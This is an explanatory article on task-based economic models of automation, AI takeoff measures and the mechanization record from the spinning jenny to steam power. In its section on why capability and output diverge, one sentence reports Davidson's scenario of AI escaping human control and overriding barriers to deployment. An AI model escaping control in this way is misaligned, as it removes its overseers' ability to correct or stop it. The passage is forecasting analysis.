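# Task-based models of automation, from nineteenth-century mechanization to gradual AI takeoff

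## Growth, tasks and takeoff: the ideas needed

Task-based models of automation are economic models that treat production as a list of tasks. A task is one step in producing a good, a service or an idea, and either a person or a machine can do it. Automation means switching a task from human labour to machines, including software. Economists use these models to study whether economic growth speeds up as machines gradually take over work, and if so, how suddenly.

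Economists built task-based models to explain mechanization. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) traces the approach to a 1998 paper by Joseph Zeira and later work by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. Forecasters now use the same models for artificial intelligence, and their projections range from a few years of upheaval to many decades of slightly faster growth. Much of that range comes from a few quantities that appear in all the models.

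### Growth rates and doubling times

A growth rate is the percentage by which output, the inflation-adjusted value of everything an economy produces, rises in a year. Growth compounds, so an economy that makes 100 units and grows at 3 percent a year makes 103 the next year and just over 106 the year after. The doubling time is the number of years output takes to double. For low rates it is roughly 70 divided by the percentage, so growth of 2 percent doubles output in about 35 years. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects the world economy to grow by 3.1 percent in 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026), and at that rate output doubles in about 23 years. Output doubles in four years at 19 percent annual growth and in one year at 100 percent.

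Growth accelerates only when the growth rate rises. An economy growing at a steady 3 percent adds more output each year, but it is not accelerating in this sense. A single improvement raises the rate only temporarily. If a new machine makes an economy 10 percent more productive but takes ten years to spread, growth is about one percentage point higher for those ten years and then returns to its earlier rate. Keeping growth high requires further improvements, which must get larger or come faster for growth to keep rising.

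### Labour, capital and what is left over

Economists describe production with a production function, a rule that turns amounts of inputs into an amount of output. The usual inputs are labour (the hours people work, adjusted for their skills) and capital (machines, buildings and software). The growth model that Robert Solow published in 1956 used a form called Cobb-Douglas:

$$Y = A \, K^{0.35} L^{0.65}$$

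Here Y is output, K is capital and L is labour. Each exponent is the share of income that goes to its input. The capital share of 0.35 is the average that Jones and Tonetti report for American private business between 1950 and 2023. Doubling both inputs doubles output, while doubling capital alone raises it by about 27 percent.

The remaining term, A, is total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not account for. Suppose a workshop with ten workers and ten sewing machines makes 100 shirts a day, and a year later it has eleven of each and makes 115. Inputs have grown by 10 percent and output by 15 percent, so TFP has grown by about 4.5 percent (115/110 ≈ 1.045).

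National statisticians make the same calculation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) reports that American output outside farming and government rose 2.6 percent in 2025, while capital input grew 2.7 percent and labour input 1.1 percent. Weighted by their shares of cost, the two inputs together grew 1.7 percent. Subtracting this from output growth gives TFP growth of 0.8 percent, using unrounded figures.

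TFP is a residual, and the agency states that it combines technological change with efficiency gains, economies of scale, the movement of resources between firms and other influences. TFP does not measure automation either. When a company buys software to do what its clerks used to do, the software counts as capital in the accounts. Part of the gain from automation can therefore appear as growth in capital and part as growth in TFP, and separating the two requires a model of which tasks the machines perform.

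### Complements and substitutes

How much a new machine changes total output depends on how well more of one thing makes up for less of another. Left and right shoes are the standard example of what economists call perfect complements, which cannot make up for each other at all. Someone with ten left shoes and ten right shoes has ten pairs, and a thousand more left shoes would not add another pair. Left shoes of the same make and size from two factories are perfect substitutes, since more from one factory makes up for a shortage from the other.

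Most cases lie between these extremes, and the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), measures where. It is the percentage change in the ratio in which producers use two things, divided by the percentage change in their relative price that caused it. Suppose machine stitching becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to hand finishing. If σ is 0.3, a shirtmaker uses only about 3 percent more stitching per unit of finishing, so spending on stitching falls by about 7 percent relative to spending on finishing. If σ is 2, the shirtmaker uses about 20 percent more, and stitching takes a larger share of the budget even though it is cheaper. The dividing line is a σ of one, below which whatever becomes cheap and plentiful also becomes a smaller share of total spending.

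A small calculation shows how much this number matters. Suppose a product needs two equally important tasks and starts with equal amounts of each. With σ held constant, increasing only one of them changes output as follows.

| σ | Twice as much of one task | A hundred times as much of one task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (left and right shoes) | no change | no change |
| 0.3 | up 25 percent | up 35 percent |
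| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | up 41 percent | 10 times |
| unlimited (perfect substitutes) | up 50 percent | about 50 times |

In the row for σ = 0.3, nearly all the gain comes early, and even an infinite amount of the plentiful task would raise output by no more than 35 percent. Whenever σ is below one, every task is essential, and a task in short supply limits total output however plentiful the others are. Jones and Tonetti call such tasks weak links.

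Solow's function fixes σ at one, and at that value a general improvement in technology cannot change how income divides between workers and owners of capital. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) recounts how economists escaped that limit by turning to functions in which σ is constant but can differ from one. Task-based models use two kinds of substitution at once. Within a task, people and machines are perfect substitutes. A combine harvester and a farmhand with a flail can both thresh grain, and the farmer picks whichever is cheaper. Between tasks, the models that Jones and Tonetti favour assume complements, since threshed grain is no use until somebody moves it and mills it. So a machine can replace workers completely at one task and still make the remaining human tasks more valuable.

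Jones and Tonetti set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3. Their evidence is partly indirect, because most studies estimate the elasticity between capital and labour as a whole. The studies they cite put that broader elasticity between 0.3 and 0.7. It should be higher than the one between tasks, because when prices change, firms can also shift tasks from people to machines. Jones and Tonetti also note that the share of American business income paid to computers has fallen since 2000, from about 4.3 percent to 3.0 percent, even though a chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. A σ below one predicts that computing's share of spending will shrink as computing becomes abundant. All of this evidence comes from economies in which people still did a large part of the work, so it is less certain that the same value would hold if machines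 did nearly everything.

### Two ways to measure a takeoff

In writing about AI, takeoff is the passage from AI with large economic effects to AI that can do nearly all human work. The word has had other meanings. In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used it for the passage from human-level AI to AI that far surpasses people. According to a summary by the research group AI Impacts, he called a takeoff fast if it lasted minutes to days, moderate if it lasted months or years, and slow if it lasted decades or centuries. The task-based literature mostly studies the period before human-level AI, when AI can do some human work but not all of it.

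In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) defines capability takeoff as the years between AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them, with each task weighted by what people earned doing it in 2020. A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the human brain does, so a plumber's diagnosis of a leak counts but turning the wrench does not. "Readily" means that reorganizing the work around AI would be profitable and would take an organization less than a year if it made this a priority. AI can automate a task, rather than merely perform it, only if there is enough computing power to run AI in place of everyone who does that task.

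Davidson concedes that the starting threshold of 20 percent is fairly arbitrary. Five percent seemed too low, since one isolated success such as self-driving vehicles might reach it, and at 50 percent the economy might already be changing radically. World output was about 100 trillion dollars a year, and around half of that paid for human labour, so 20 percent of that labour was worth roughly 10 trillion dollars a year.

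Output takeoff instead refers to how quickly production accelerates. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, the long version of the same study, Davidson measures it as the time growth takes to rise from 5 to 20 percent a year. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed the better-known test in 2018. Under his test, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year, and fast if the one-year doubling comes first.

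"Slow" here describes the shape of the growth curve, and a slow takeoff can still happen very quickly. Suppose growth is 10, 15, 25 and 40 percent in four successive years and then reaches 100 percent. Output multiplies by 2.2 over the first four years, so this counts as a slow takeoff, even though the world goes from fairly ordinary growth to annual doubling in five years. If growth in those four years were instead 3, 5, 10 and 30 percent, output would multiply by only 1.55 before the jump, and the takeoff would count as fast. The essay *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* objects to the label for this reason and prefers "smooth".

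The same test works at other speeds, so an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling. AI Impacts searched estimates of past world output for periods in which output doubled without first having doubled over an interval four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and probably another between 10,000 and 4000 BC, where the figures are rough reconstructions at best. The Industrial Revolution, the largest acceleration in reliable economic records, does not qualify, so it was a slow takeoff by Christiano's standard. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, the doubling time of world output falls from 223 years in the period ending in 1820 to 83 years by 1870 and 33 by 1913, so each figure is between a third and a half of the one before.

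Whether AI would pass the same test depends partly on σ. In a discussion under the post *a slow takeoff might still look fast*, a reply evidently by Christiano considers the case where AI is a perfect substitute for people, so total output is human output plus AI output. Suppose people produce 100 units and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling starts when AI also produces 100, because the total then goes from 200 to 400. Four years earlier, AI produced about 1 unit and the total was 101. The total has therefore nearly doubled over those four years, and ordinary growth in human output is enough to complete the doubling. If AI output quadrupled each year instead, the one-year doubling would start from a total of 150, and output would have grown by only about half in the four years before.

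So if AI and people are perfect substitutes, the boundary is near a tripling each year. The reply adds that even modest complementarity between them slows takeoff considerably, because AI raises the value of human work well before it can replace that work. Its author had raised their estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff from 30 percent to 40 or 50 percent, with most of that probability close to the boundary. Others in the discussion thought complementarity would be too weak to matter.

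### Why capability and output can come apart

AI capabilities can advance faster than economic output. In a companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson gives three reasons: new technologies usually take decades to noticeably affect growth, workers and firms that stand to lose will try to block them, and people will hesitate to hand over important decisions even to systems that have proved reliable.

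Complementarity is a further reason, and it would remain even if adoption were instant. Building a house takes materials and equipment that no amount of thinking can replace. In Davidson's growth model, unlimited cognitive labour combined with today's machines and technology raises world output only about fourfold. Jones (2026) gives a smaller example in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. Computers invert matrices very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix is worth inverting.

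The world economy has such a gap in 2026. Investment in AI is adding to demand, but the IMF considers it an open question whether productivity gains will follow, Hou Xintong (2026) reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

Output can also accelerate faster than capability. If regulation or caution delays the use of weaker systems but not stronger ones, years of accumulated ability could reach the economy at once. Davidson also considers AI companies that keep their best systems for their own research and release them late, and AI that escapes human control and overrides those barriers. In all these cases output statistics would show little in advance, so Davidson treats capability as the main measure and output as a lagging one. But nobody can yet directly measure what percentage of cognitive tasks AI could do, whereas governments publish output figures every quarter.

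### Mechanization as evidence

Both kinds of forecast need a record of what happens when machines replace human work piece by piece, and mechanization provides the longest one. In the slides *Past Automation and Future AI*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) start this record at the Industrial Revolution and trace one job, working the soil, from hoes to horse-drawn ploughs, then tractors, then satellite-steered tractors. With a record this long, researchers can check how fast machines took over tasks, what delayed them and how growth changed over the same period. The record provides much less evidence about the end of the process. Davidson guesses that machines may have taken over more than 80 percent of the cognitive tasks people did in 1700, when most people farmed, using methods that come nowhere near doing the rest.

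## What happens to output when machines take over some tasks

The oldest task-based model dates from 1961. *Automation and Unemployment* (Nakamura and Zeira, 2018) credits it to the economist David Champernowne, who derived an economy's overall production function from choices between workers and machines for individual tasks. *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* (Zeira, 1998) made the idea part of a theory of growth, in which inventions reduce the labour needed to make something but raise the capital needed. Producers adopt these inventions only where wages are high enough to justify the extra capital. As a result, only countries with high productivity adopt them, which widens their lead over the rest.

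*Machines as Engines of Growth* (Zeira 2006) extended this into an account of industrialization. In this model, the economy makes one final product from many intermediate goods, which correspond to tasks, and either people or machines can make each good. The goods are ordered so that the machines needed to make them become more expensive, without limit, toward the end of the list, where Zeira puts jobs such as engineer and chief executive. When machines take over one good, they make more of it, which raises the value of the work people still do on the others. Wages rise, so further machines become worth buying. This loop never stops in a sufficiently productive economy, but it eventually stops in a less productive one. In a very unproductive economy, no machine is ever worth buying.

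In a 2019 book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones reduce Zeira's model to its simplest form. One worker can do one unit of any task, and once the task is automated, one unit of capital can do it instead. When σ equals one, this gives Solow's Cobb-Douglas function, except that the exponent on capital is now the share of tasks that machines do, weighted by importance. Long-run growth in output per person equals TFP growth divided by one minus that exponent. If TFP grows by 1 percent a year, output per person grows by 1.5 percent when machines do a third of the work and by 2 percent when they do half. Growth is higher in the second case because extra output pays for extra machines, which now do more of the production.

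Automation should have raised both growth and the capital share, but in the United States neither rose for most of the twentieth century. Acemoglu and Restrepo dealt with this by letting the list of tasks change. In their model, research can either automate an old task or invent a new one for people to do. If both happen at the same pace, the automated share, the capital share and the growth rate can all stay constant. Aghion and colleagues kept the list fixed and set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, below one. As machines make some tasks cheaper, spending shifts to the tasks people still do, which holds down the capital share.

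In that 2019 model, a unit of capital always does as much of a task as a worker, and the path of automation is an assumption. Jones and Tonetti let the productivity of people and machines differ from task to task and grow at different rates. Their model then determines which tasks switch to machines, and when.

### When a task goes to machines

The model of Jones and Tonetti has two equations. Leaving out the weights they attach to more and less important tasks, these are:

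$$Y = Z\left(\int_0^1 Y_i^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\,di\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

$$Y_i = \psi_{ki}K_i + \psi_{\ell i}L_i$$

The tasks lie along a line from 0 to 1, and Y<sub>i</sub> is the amount of task i that gets done. K<sub>i</sub> and L<sub>i</sub> are the machines and workers assigned to it. The two ψ (psi) terms are productivities, meaning how much of task i one machine or one worker can do. Z covers everything else that affects output, such as better product quality. The second equation adds the work of machines and people, which makes them substitutes within a task. σ governs substitution between tasks and is below one.

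A firm that wants a given amount of task i compares two costs. If a worker earns w a year, one unit of the task costs w/ψ<sub>ℓi</sub> by hand. If a machine costs r a year to rent, the same unit costs r/ψ<sub>ki</sub> by machine. The machine is at least as cheap when

$$\frac{\psi_{ki}}{r} \ge \frac{\psi_{\ell i}}{w}$$

Under the switching condition, a task goes to machines when they produce at least as much per dollar of rent as labour does per dollar of wages.

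Suppose a clerk earns 40,000 dollars a year and processes 10,000 insurance claims, which costs the insurer 4 dollars a claim. A machine that processes 12,000 claims a year and rents for 60,000 dollars costs 5 dollars a claim, so the insurer keeps the clerk even though the machine is faster. The insurer switches to the machine if its rent falls below 48,000 dollars or the clerk's wage rises above 50,000. For the same reason, a machine that is slower than a person can still replace them if it is cheap enough.

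Rearranging the condition gives ψ<sub>ki</sub>/ψ<sub>ℓi</sub> ≥ r/w. The right-hand side is the same for every task, so whether a task is automated depends on how good machines are at it relative to people. If the tasks are ordered from the highest ratio to the lowest, machines do all of them up to the point where the ratio falls to r/w. The fraction of tasks up to that point, counting each task equally, is the automated share β. A rise in wages lowers r/w, so machines take over more tasks without any new invention, which keeps Zeira's loop going.

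### A factory with ten tasks

Suppose a factory has 100 workers and ten equally important tasks, with ten people on each. Machines take over five of the tasks, and the 50 people who did them move to the other five. Each of those five tasks now has 20 workers instead of ten, so people get twice as much of it done. If the machines also double the output of their five tasks, the factory makes twice as much as before with the same workforce.

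Output doubles for any value of σ because all ten tasks grow in proportion. This requires enough machines to double the work done on the automated tasks. If one machine does the work of one person, the factory needs 100 machines, 20 for each automated task, although only 50 people have moved.

Suppose the factory has ten tasks and 100 workers but only 50 machines. If it puts ten machines on each of five tasks and 20 people on each of the others, output rises by just 25 percent when σ is 0.3. It would do better to automate less, giving the machines three tasks and a third of a fourth. Every task would then have the equivalent of 15 workers, and output would be 50 percent higher than without machines. Aghion and colleagues show that when a machine and a worker are equally productive, automating a little more raises output only if K/β is greater than L/(1−β), meaning that each automated task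 has more machines than each remaining task has workers.

The example also assumes that people switch tasks immediately and are equally good at all of them. Nakamura and Zeira relax the first assumption. In their model, people who lose a task to a machine spend one period looking for other work, so automation causes some unemployment even though it raises wages later.

### Labour concentrates and capital spreads

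Jones and Tonetti give general formulas for a simple case. People are equally good at every task, machines are equally good at every task they can do at all, and wherever a machine can do the task it is the cheaper option. Total output then depends only on the total amounts of capital and labour:

$$Y = \left((BK)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (AL)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

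$$A = Z\left(\frac{1}{1-\beta}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}\psi_\ell \qquad\qquad B = Z\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}\psi_k$$

A is now the productivity of labour (in Solow's function it stood for TFP), and B is the productivity of capital. When machines take over more tasks, β rises, which raises A and lowers B.

With a larger β, machines cover more tasks, which raises capital's contribution to output, but each task gets fewer machines, which lowers it. When σ is below one, the second effect is stronger, because tasks with few machines limit total output. Labour's contribution rises in this case, because people cover fewer tasks and each task has more of them. If σ were above one, a larger β would raise capital's contribution and lower labour's.

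Suppose the ten-task factory now has 300 machines, each doing the work of one person, and σ is 0.3. At first the machines do five tasks, with 60 machines on each and 20 people on each of the others. When the machines take over a sixth task, the number of machines per automated task falls to 50 and the number of workers per remaining task rises to 25. In the formulas, B falls by 23 percent and A rises by 38 percent. Output rises by 27 percent because the factory had plenty of machines and few people. Each further machine added to the six tasks would raise output by less, since the four human tasks are weak links.

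Automation lowers the productivity of capital, B, only because the same machines now cover more tasks. Each machine still works as well as before. Better machines, meaning a higher ψ<sub>k</sub>, raise B. The two effects can happen at the same time and partly offset each other in the data. Jones and Tonetti find that B has fallen for American business since 1950, and they interpret this as a possible sign of automation.

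The distinction also settles an old disagreement among economists over whether a better computer is like having more computers or like giving its user more hours in the day. In the task model, a better computer raises ψ<sub>k</sub> on the tasks that computers do. It does not make people better at the tasks they still do unaided, although it can raise their wages.

### Why the switch itself adds nothing to TFP

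Jones and Tonetti prove that if wages, rents and productivities change smoothly, automation adds nothing to total factor productivity (TFP) at the moment a task switches from labor to machines.

The ten-task factory shows why. Its output doubled, but it also went from no machines to 100. Suppose a machine costs as much per year as the worker it replaces, so the firm is indifferent between them. The factory then pays for 200 units of input instead of 100 and makes twice as much. Output per worker has doubled, but the cost per unit of output and TFP have not changed.

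The general version splits TFP growth into four parts:

$$g_{TFP} = g_Z + s_K\,g_k + s_L\,g_\ell + \text{switching gain}$$

Here g<sub>k</sub> is the average rate at which machines improve at the tasks they already do, g<sub>ℓ</sub> is the same for people, and s<sub>K</sub> and s<sub>L</sub> are the shares of income going to capital and labour. The switching gain is proportional to the difference between the cost of doing the newly automated tasks with labour and the cost with machines. When change is smooth, firms switch a task just as the two costs become equal, so the gain is zero.

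The switch changes the effect of later improvements. Suppose that a year later each machine in the factory can do 10 percent more work for the same rent. The factory needs 91 machines instead of 100, and its total costs fall by about 4.5 percent. If people had still been doing those five tasks, the better machines would have saved the factory nothing. The benefit of automation comes from moving tasks to machines, which improve faster than people do.

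The amount of growth credited to automation depends on how long one keeps counting gains after a machine takes over a task. Jones and Tonetti compare this with asking how much growth comes from new companies. New companies account for very little growth if Apple and Google count as new only in their first year, but for nearly all of it if every company founded since 1900 counts as new. A study that compares a factory with robots to one without them, several years after installation, also measures how much the robots have improved since then.

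The immediate gain is zero only if the switch to machines is smooth. If the factory's machines had arrived at a tenth of a worker's cost, the cost per unit of output would have fallen by 45 percent at once. The formulas for A and B allow for such gains because, in that simple case, a machine may already be much cheaper than people when it first becomes able to do a task. An example would be software that fails at a task until a new version does it for almost nothing. Jones and Tonetti mention that such jumps are possible, but their accounting of past growth assumes smooth switching.

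### New tasks and new procedures

The list of tasks changes over time. Nobody repaired computers or typed data into spreadsheets in 1900. If new work keeps appearing, a model with a fixed list may exaggerate how close machines are to doing everything.

Acemoglu and Restrepo's new tasks answer the objection directly, but they are hard to combine with weak links. Suppose 100 workers are spread evenly over n tasks. In the production function that Nakamura and Zeira use, output is then proportional to n<sup>1/(σ−1)</sup>. Going from ten tasks to eleven raises output by 10 percent if σ is 2. If σ is 0.3, it lowers output by 13 percent, because the eleventh task is one more weak link and takes workers away from the other ten, so no firm would choose to add it. Nakamura and Zeira want firms to adopt every new task, so they need a σ above one, whereas Jones and Tonetti assume it is below one.

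In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, as Nakamura and Zeira describe it, each new task replaces an old one, and people are more productive at newer tasks. The number of tasks therefore stays the same, and a new task can be worth adopting even when tasks are complements.

Jones and Tonetti instead define each task so broadly that people have always done it. Tilling the soil is one task, and hoes, ploughs and tractors are used in different procedures for it. Firms use whichever procedure is cheapest, so inventing a new one has the same effect in the equations as raising ψ<sub>k</sub> or ψ<sub>ℓ</sub> for the old task. Typing figures into a spreadsheet would be a new procedure for keeping accounts.

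This works well for farming, where the broad tasks have hardly changed, but less well for goods that had no earlier counterpart. Jones and Tonetti explored a version in which new goods bring new tasks. They report that it makes the model much more complicated but gives many of the same predictions, and they leave it to future research.

Whether a model allows new tasks matters most for where automation ends up. If it does, human work can appear as fast as machines take it over, so the automated share, β, need never approach 100 percent. Jones and Tonetti use a fixed list of tasks and assume that no task ever returns to people, so β can only rise or stay the same. In their model, a new procedure that makes people more productive can delay a task's automation but cannot increase the human share.

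Models with new tasks make their own strong assumption that the new tasks start out as work for people. The switching condition does not require this. If a machine is cheaper when a task first appears, the task goes to the machine from the start. Nakamura and Zeira conclude that people's tasks must multiply faster than machines take them over, so that unemployment from automation fades. This conclusion rests partly on their assumption that labour's share of income will never fall to zero, which they call an assumption about the future.

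## When machines become cheaper than people: from steam power to AI

The switching condition compares what a machine and a worker each produce for a dollar, so the same machine can be profitable in one country and lose money in another. The economic historian Robert Allen based his explanation of the Industrial Revolution on this point. In his account, British wages were high and British coal was cheap, so machines that saved labour by using more capital and energy became profitable in Britain first. Such machines took years to develop, and developing them was worthwhile only where people would then use them.

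### The spinning jenny in three countries

A woman at a spinning wheel drew out and twisted one thread at a time. The spinning jenny, which the Lancashire weaver James Hargreaves developed in the mid-1760s, ran a row of spindles from a single wheel. Allen (2007), in *The Industrial Revolution in Miniature*, estimated that a jenny with 24 spindles roughly tripled what a woman could spin in an hour. The jenny cost about 70 shillings, while a spinning wheel rarely cost more than one shilling.

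To see whether a spinner should buy one, Allen calculated the rate of return, which is the interest rate ρ at which the yearly savings just repay the purchase price J:

$$J = \sum_{t=1}^{10} \frac{w\,\Delta L - m}{(1+\rho)^t} \qquad\qquad \Delta L = Y D\left(1-\frac{1}{P}\right)$$

Here w is a full day's pay, m is yearly upkeep and ΔL is the number of full days of work the jenny saves each year. ΔL depends on the days worked in a year (Y), the fraction of each day spent spinning (D) and the increase in output per hour (P).

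Most spinners worked at home and part-time. Allen assumed that they worked 250 days a year for 40 percent of a full day, or the equivalent of 100 full days. With a jenny, they could spin the same amount of yarn in 33 full days, saving 67. At the English wage of 6¼ pence a day, the time saved was worth about 35 shillings a year (a shilling was 12 pence). Upkeep cost 7 shillings a year. The remaining 28 shillings a year, over the jenny's ten-year life, gave a return of 38 percent.

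| | England | France | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a jenny | 70 shillings | 140 livres | estimated from an index |
| A spinner's full-day pay | 6¼ pence | 9 sous | estimated from men's pay |
| Price in days of pay | 134 | 311 | |
| Rate of return | 38 percent | 2.5 percent | −5.2 percent |
| Jennies in use | about 20,000 (Britain, 1788) | about 900 (1790) | none on record |

Other investments at the time returned about 15 percent, so by this reckoning the jenny was worth buying in England but not in France. French producers knew about the jenny. The French government's inspector of manufactures had one brought from Lancashire in 1771 and promoted copies, but almost all the French machines ended up in state-supported factories.

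Some of Allen's inputs are weak. He found no price for a 24-spindle jenny, so he halved the price of larger ones. His figures for upkeep and working life are based on a hand-operated spinning machine that the Indian government promoted in the 1950s. He warned that his estimate of the return in India was conjectural. But the gap between English and French returns holds under a wide range of assumptions. When Allen varied the hours worked and the gain in speed, the English return ranged from 12 to 59 percent, and the French return reached 15 percent in only one case.

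A more important assumption is that Allen's spinner makes the same amount of yarn as before and takes the gain as free time. In 2011 the economists Ugo Gragnolati, Daniele Moschella and Emanuele Pugliese objected that she would more likely keep working and sell more yarn. With Allen's other figures, a French spinner who did this and still got the same price per pound would gain 200 days' pay a year instead of 67, and her return would exceed 50 percent.

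Allen (2018) agrees in *Spinning their Wheels* that this version is more realistic, but replies that the jenny is still profitable only in England once the other steps in making yarn are counted. Cotton has to be cleaned and carded (combed into loose strands) before anyone can spin it. Allen put the labour in a pound of yarn at 2.07 days, of which spinning took one day. Tripling the speed of spinning alone cuts the total to 1.4 days. Because carding now limits her output, a woman who does every step herself makes only about 48 percent more yarn.

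### Were British wages really high?

In Allen's wage series, full-time spinners earned about 8 pence a day in the mid-eighteenth century. In *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, the historians Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider traced this series to a handful of pamphlets and travellers' reports, some by people with a stake in the wool trade. They collected more than 2,500 observations of spinners' pay from account books, workhouses, spinning schools and merchants' papers. They found that most spinners earned 3 or 4 pence a day, and that their pay did not rise much before the spinning jenny appeared.

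Allen answered that these were largely the earnings of part-time workers. He had always assumed that a typical spinner earned 40 percent of full-time pay, or about 3.2 pence a day, which is close to what Humphries and Schneider found. He also argued that spinning schools and poor relief selected people who were bad at spinning.

In their rejoinder, *Losing the Thread*, Humphries and Schneider added some 1,700 observations and shifted the argument to piece rates. Merchants paid by the pound of yarn, so they paid the same whether a pound took one day or two to spin. If costly labour prompted the invention of the jenny, the price of spinning a pound should have risen around 1760, but the records show no such rise. They also pointed out that Allen had dropped a figure of 12 pence a day that had produced the peak in his earlier series at about the time of the inventions.

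The jenny's return depends less on whether spinners worked part-time than both sides of the dispute suggest. Allen's formula multiplies full-day pay by the fraction of the day worked, so only the product, a spinner's actual daily earnings, matters. His English case implies 2.5 pence a day. If spinners earned 3 pence on each of 250 days, the return rises to nearly 50 percent, whether they earned it in a full day or half of one. The return would be lower for women who spent weeks waiting for fibre, as many apparently did. Low pay therefore does not show that the jenny was unprofitable in England.

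The archival evidence is a bigger problem for Allen's account of timing, since it shows no sharp rise in spinning costs that would explain why the jenny appeared in the 1760s. It also weakens his comparison with France. Allen took both countries' wages from the traveller Arthur Young, one of the commentators whom Humphries and Schneider distrust. Nobody in this exchange produced account-book evidence of similar quality for French spinners.

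Judy Stephenson's *On archives, macroeconomics and labour markets* (2017) raised a different problem, with the builders' wages that economists often use to compare pay across Europe. It reported that the standard London figures came from contractors' bills. The contractors kept part of the money, and a surviving wage book from the building of St Paul's Cathedral shows that the men received considerably less than was billed. If pay was 25 percent lower than historians had thought, London labourers' wages no longer stand out from those in other advanced cities of north-western Europe.

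Allen estimated from the same records that the correction is about 8 percent for craftsmen and 17 percent for labourers, and that workers on piece rates may have made up the difference. In *Real wages once more*, Allen (2018) concluded that no plausible adjustment would change England's position relative to the rest of the world. Stephenson (2018), in *Mistaken wages*, maintained that the day rates Allen relied on were not wages.

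The switching condition depends on what labour costs the person who hires it. In *Random thoughts on critiques of Allen's theory of the Industrial Revolution*, Pseudoerasmus (2016) makes this point about Stephenson's finding, noting that a client who paid the contractor's full rate faced expensive labour even if the labourer received little of the money. The same survey notes that Scotland industrialized almost as early as England despite its different wages, which is harder to reconcile with Allen's theory.

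### Cheap labour and skilled mechanics

*The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution* (Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda, 2020) compares England's 41 counties between the 1760s and the 1830s. The textile industry grew in the low-wage north and declined in the south, where wages had been higher, which is the opposite of what a simple high-wage theory would predict. The estimated elasticity is −6, meaning that a county with wages 1 percent higher in the 1760s had a share of men working in textiles about 6 percent lower in 1831.

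The other strong predictor was mechanical skill, with an elasticity of 2. Kelly and colleagues measured it by counting mechanics and toolmakers aged 60 or over in the 1851 census by county of birth, since most of these men would have trained in the 1790s. New mills might have attracted mechanics rather than the reverse, so the researchers also used the mid-eighteenth-century cost of a watchmaking apprenticeship, which should have been low where such skills were common. The results hardly changed. Wages, skills and access to markets together explained about 70 percent of the variation between counties, while literacy, local banks and proximity to coal explained almost none.

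Any competent carpenter could build a spinning jenny, but the machines that followed had metal rollers and gears that had to mesh precisely, so mill owners advertised for clockmakers to build them. Skilled mechanics affect the switching condition by making a machine cheaper to buy, better at its task and quicker to repair. These all lower the machine's cost per unit of work, so it can be cheaper to use than even low-wage labour. Kelly and colleagues add that highly skilled workers cost considerably less to hire in England than in France, which is why a steady flow of them moved to France.

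These findings do not refute Allen's comparison between countries. A manufacturer choosing between Lancashire and Kent could use the same English machines and mechanics in either place, and would pay less for workers to tend the machines where wages were low. A French manufacturer faced different prices for machines as well as for labour. Allen argued that if low wages had caused mechanization, the Industrial Revolution would have happened in India. The evidence seems to favour a version of his argument in which mechanization depends on the price of machine work relative to hand work, and skills affect that relative price at least as much as wages do.

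### Why steam took a century to win

The other half of Allen's case concerned coal. Early steam engines burned so much of it that they made sense mainly where it was very cheap. The engineer John Smeaton measured fifteen engines at Newcastle in 1769, and *A treatise on the cornish pumping engine (Appendix G)* gives their average as 5.59 million pounds of water lifted one foot per bushel of coal. At 84 pounds to the bushel, an engine burned about 30 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, the work done by one horsepower in an hour.

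Merchants and Mechanics' *The Steam Engine* (2018) describes the later improvements. Smeaton's best version of the older engine, invented by Thomas Newcomen, needed 17.6 pounds. James Watt's engine needed 8.8 because it condensed the steam in a separate chamber, which avoided heating and cooling the cylinder at every stroke. By the mid-1830s, many small changes had cut this to 3.5.

For a ten-horsepower engine running 3,000 hours a year, this is the difference between burning about 400 tons of coal and burning 47. The lower consumption makes it practical to run the engine in a town that brings its coal in by canal, rather than only next to a coal mine.

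Steam engines in mills mostly replaced waterwheels rather than people, but mill owners faced the same kind of cost comparison. The earliest engines moved too unevenly to drive anything except pumps, so mills kept their waterwheels. Later engines ran more smoothly but were still expensive. *Comparative Costs of Leading British Steam Models in Relation to Water Power* puts the yearly cost of engines from Boulton and Watt and a close competitor at 24 to 25 pounds per horsepower, including interest, repairs, fuel and the engineman's wages. By the 1840s, compound engines, which use the same steam twice, had brought this below 15 pounds and narrowed the gap with water power.

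US census takers recorded the power source of individual mills. Hornbeck, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Gaining Steam*, digitized these records for flour and lumber mills from 1850 to 1880, about 80,000 observations. New mills were four times as likely to use steam as existing water mills were to switch to it.

A mill owner with a working waterwheel may keep it even when steam would be cheaper for a new mill, because the wheel is already paid for. Suppose a wheel, its dam and its millpond cost the equivalent of $1,000 a year to build and $200 a year to run, while steam costs $1,100 a year in total. Someone starting a mill would choose steam, since waterpower would cost $1,200 a year. An owner who already has the dam would keep the wheel, which costs only $200 a year to run. Economists call the money spent on the dam a sunk cost, since the owner cannot get it back by switching.

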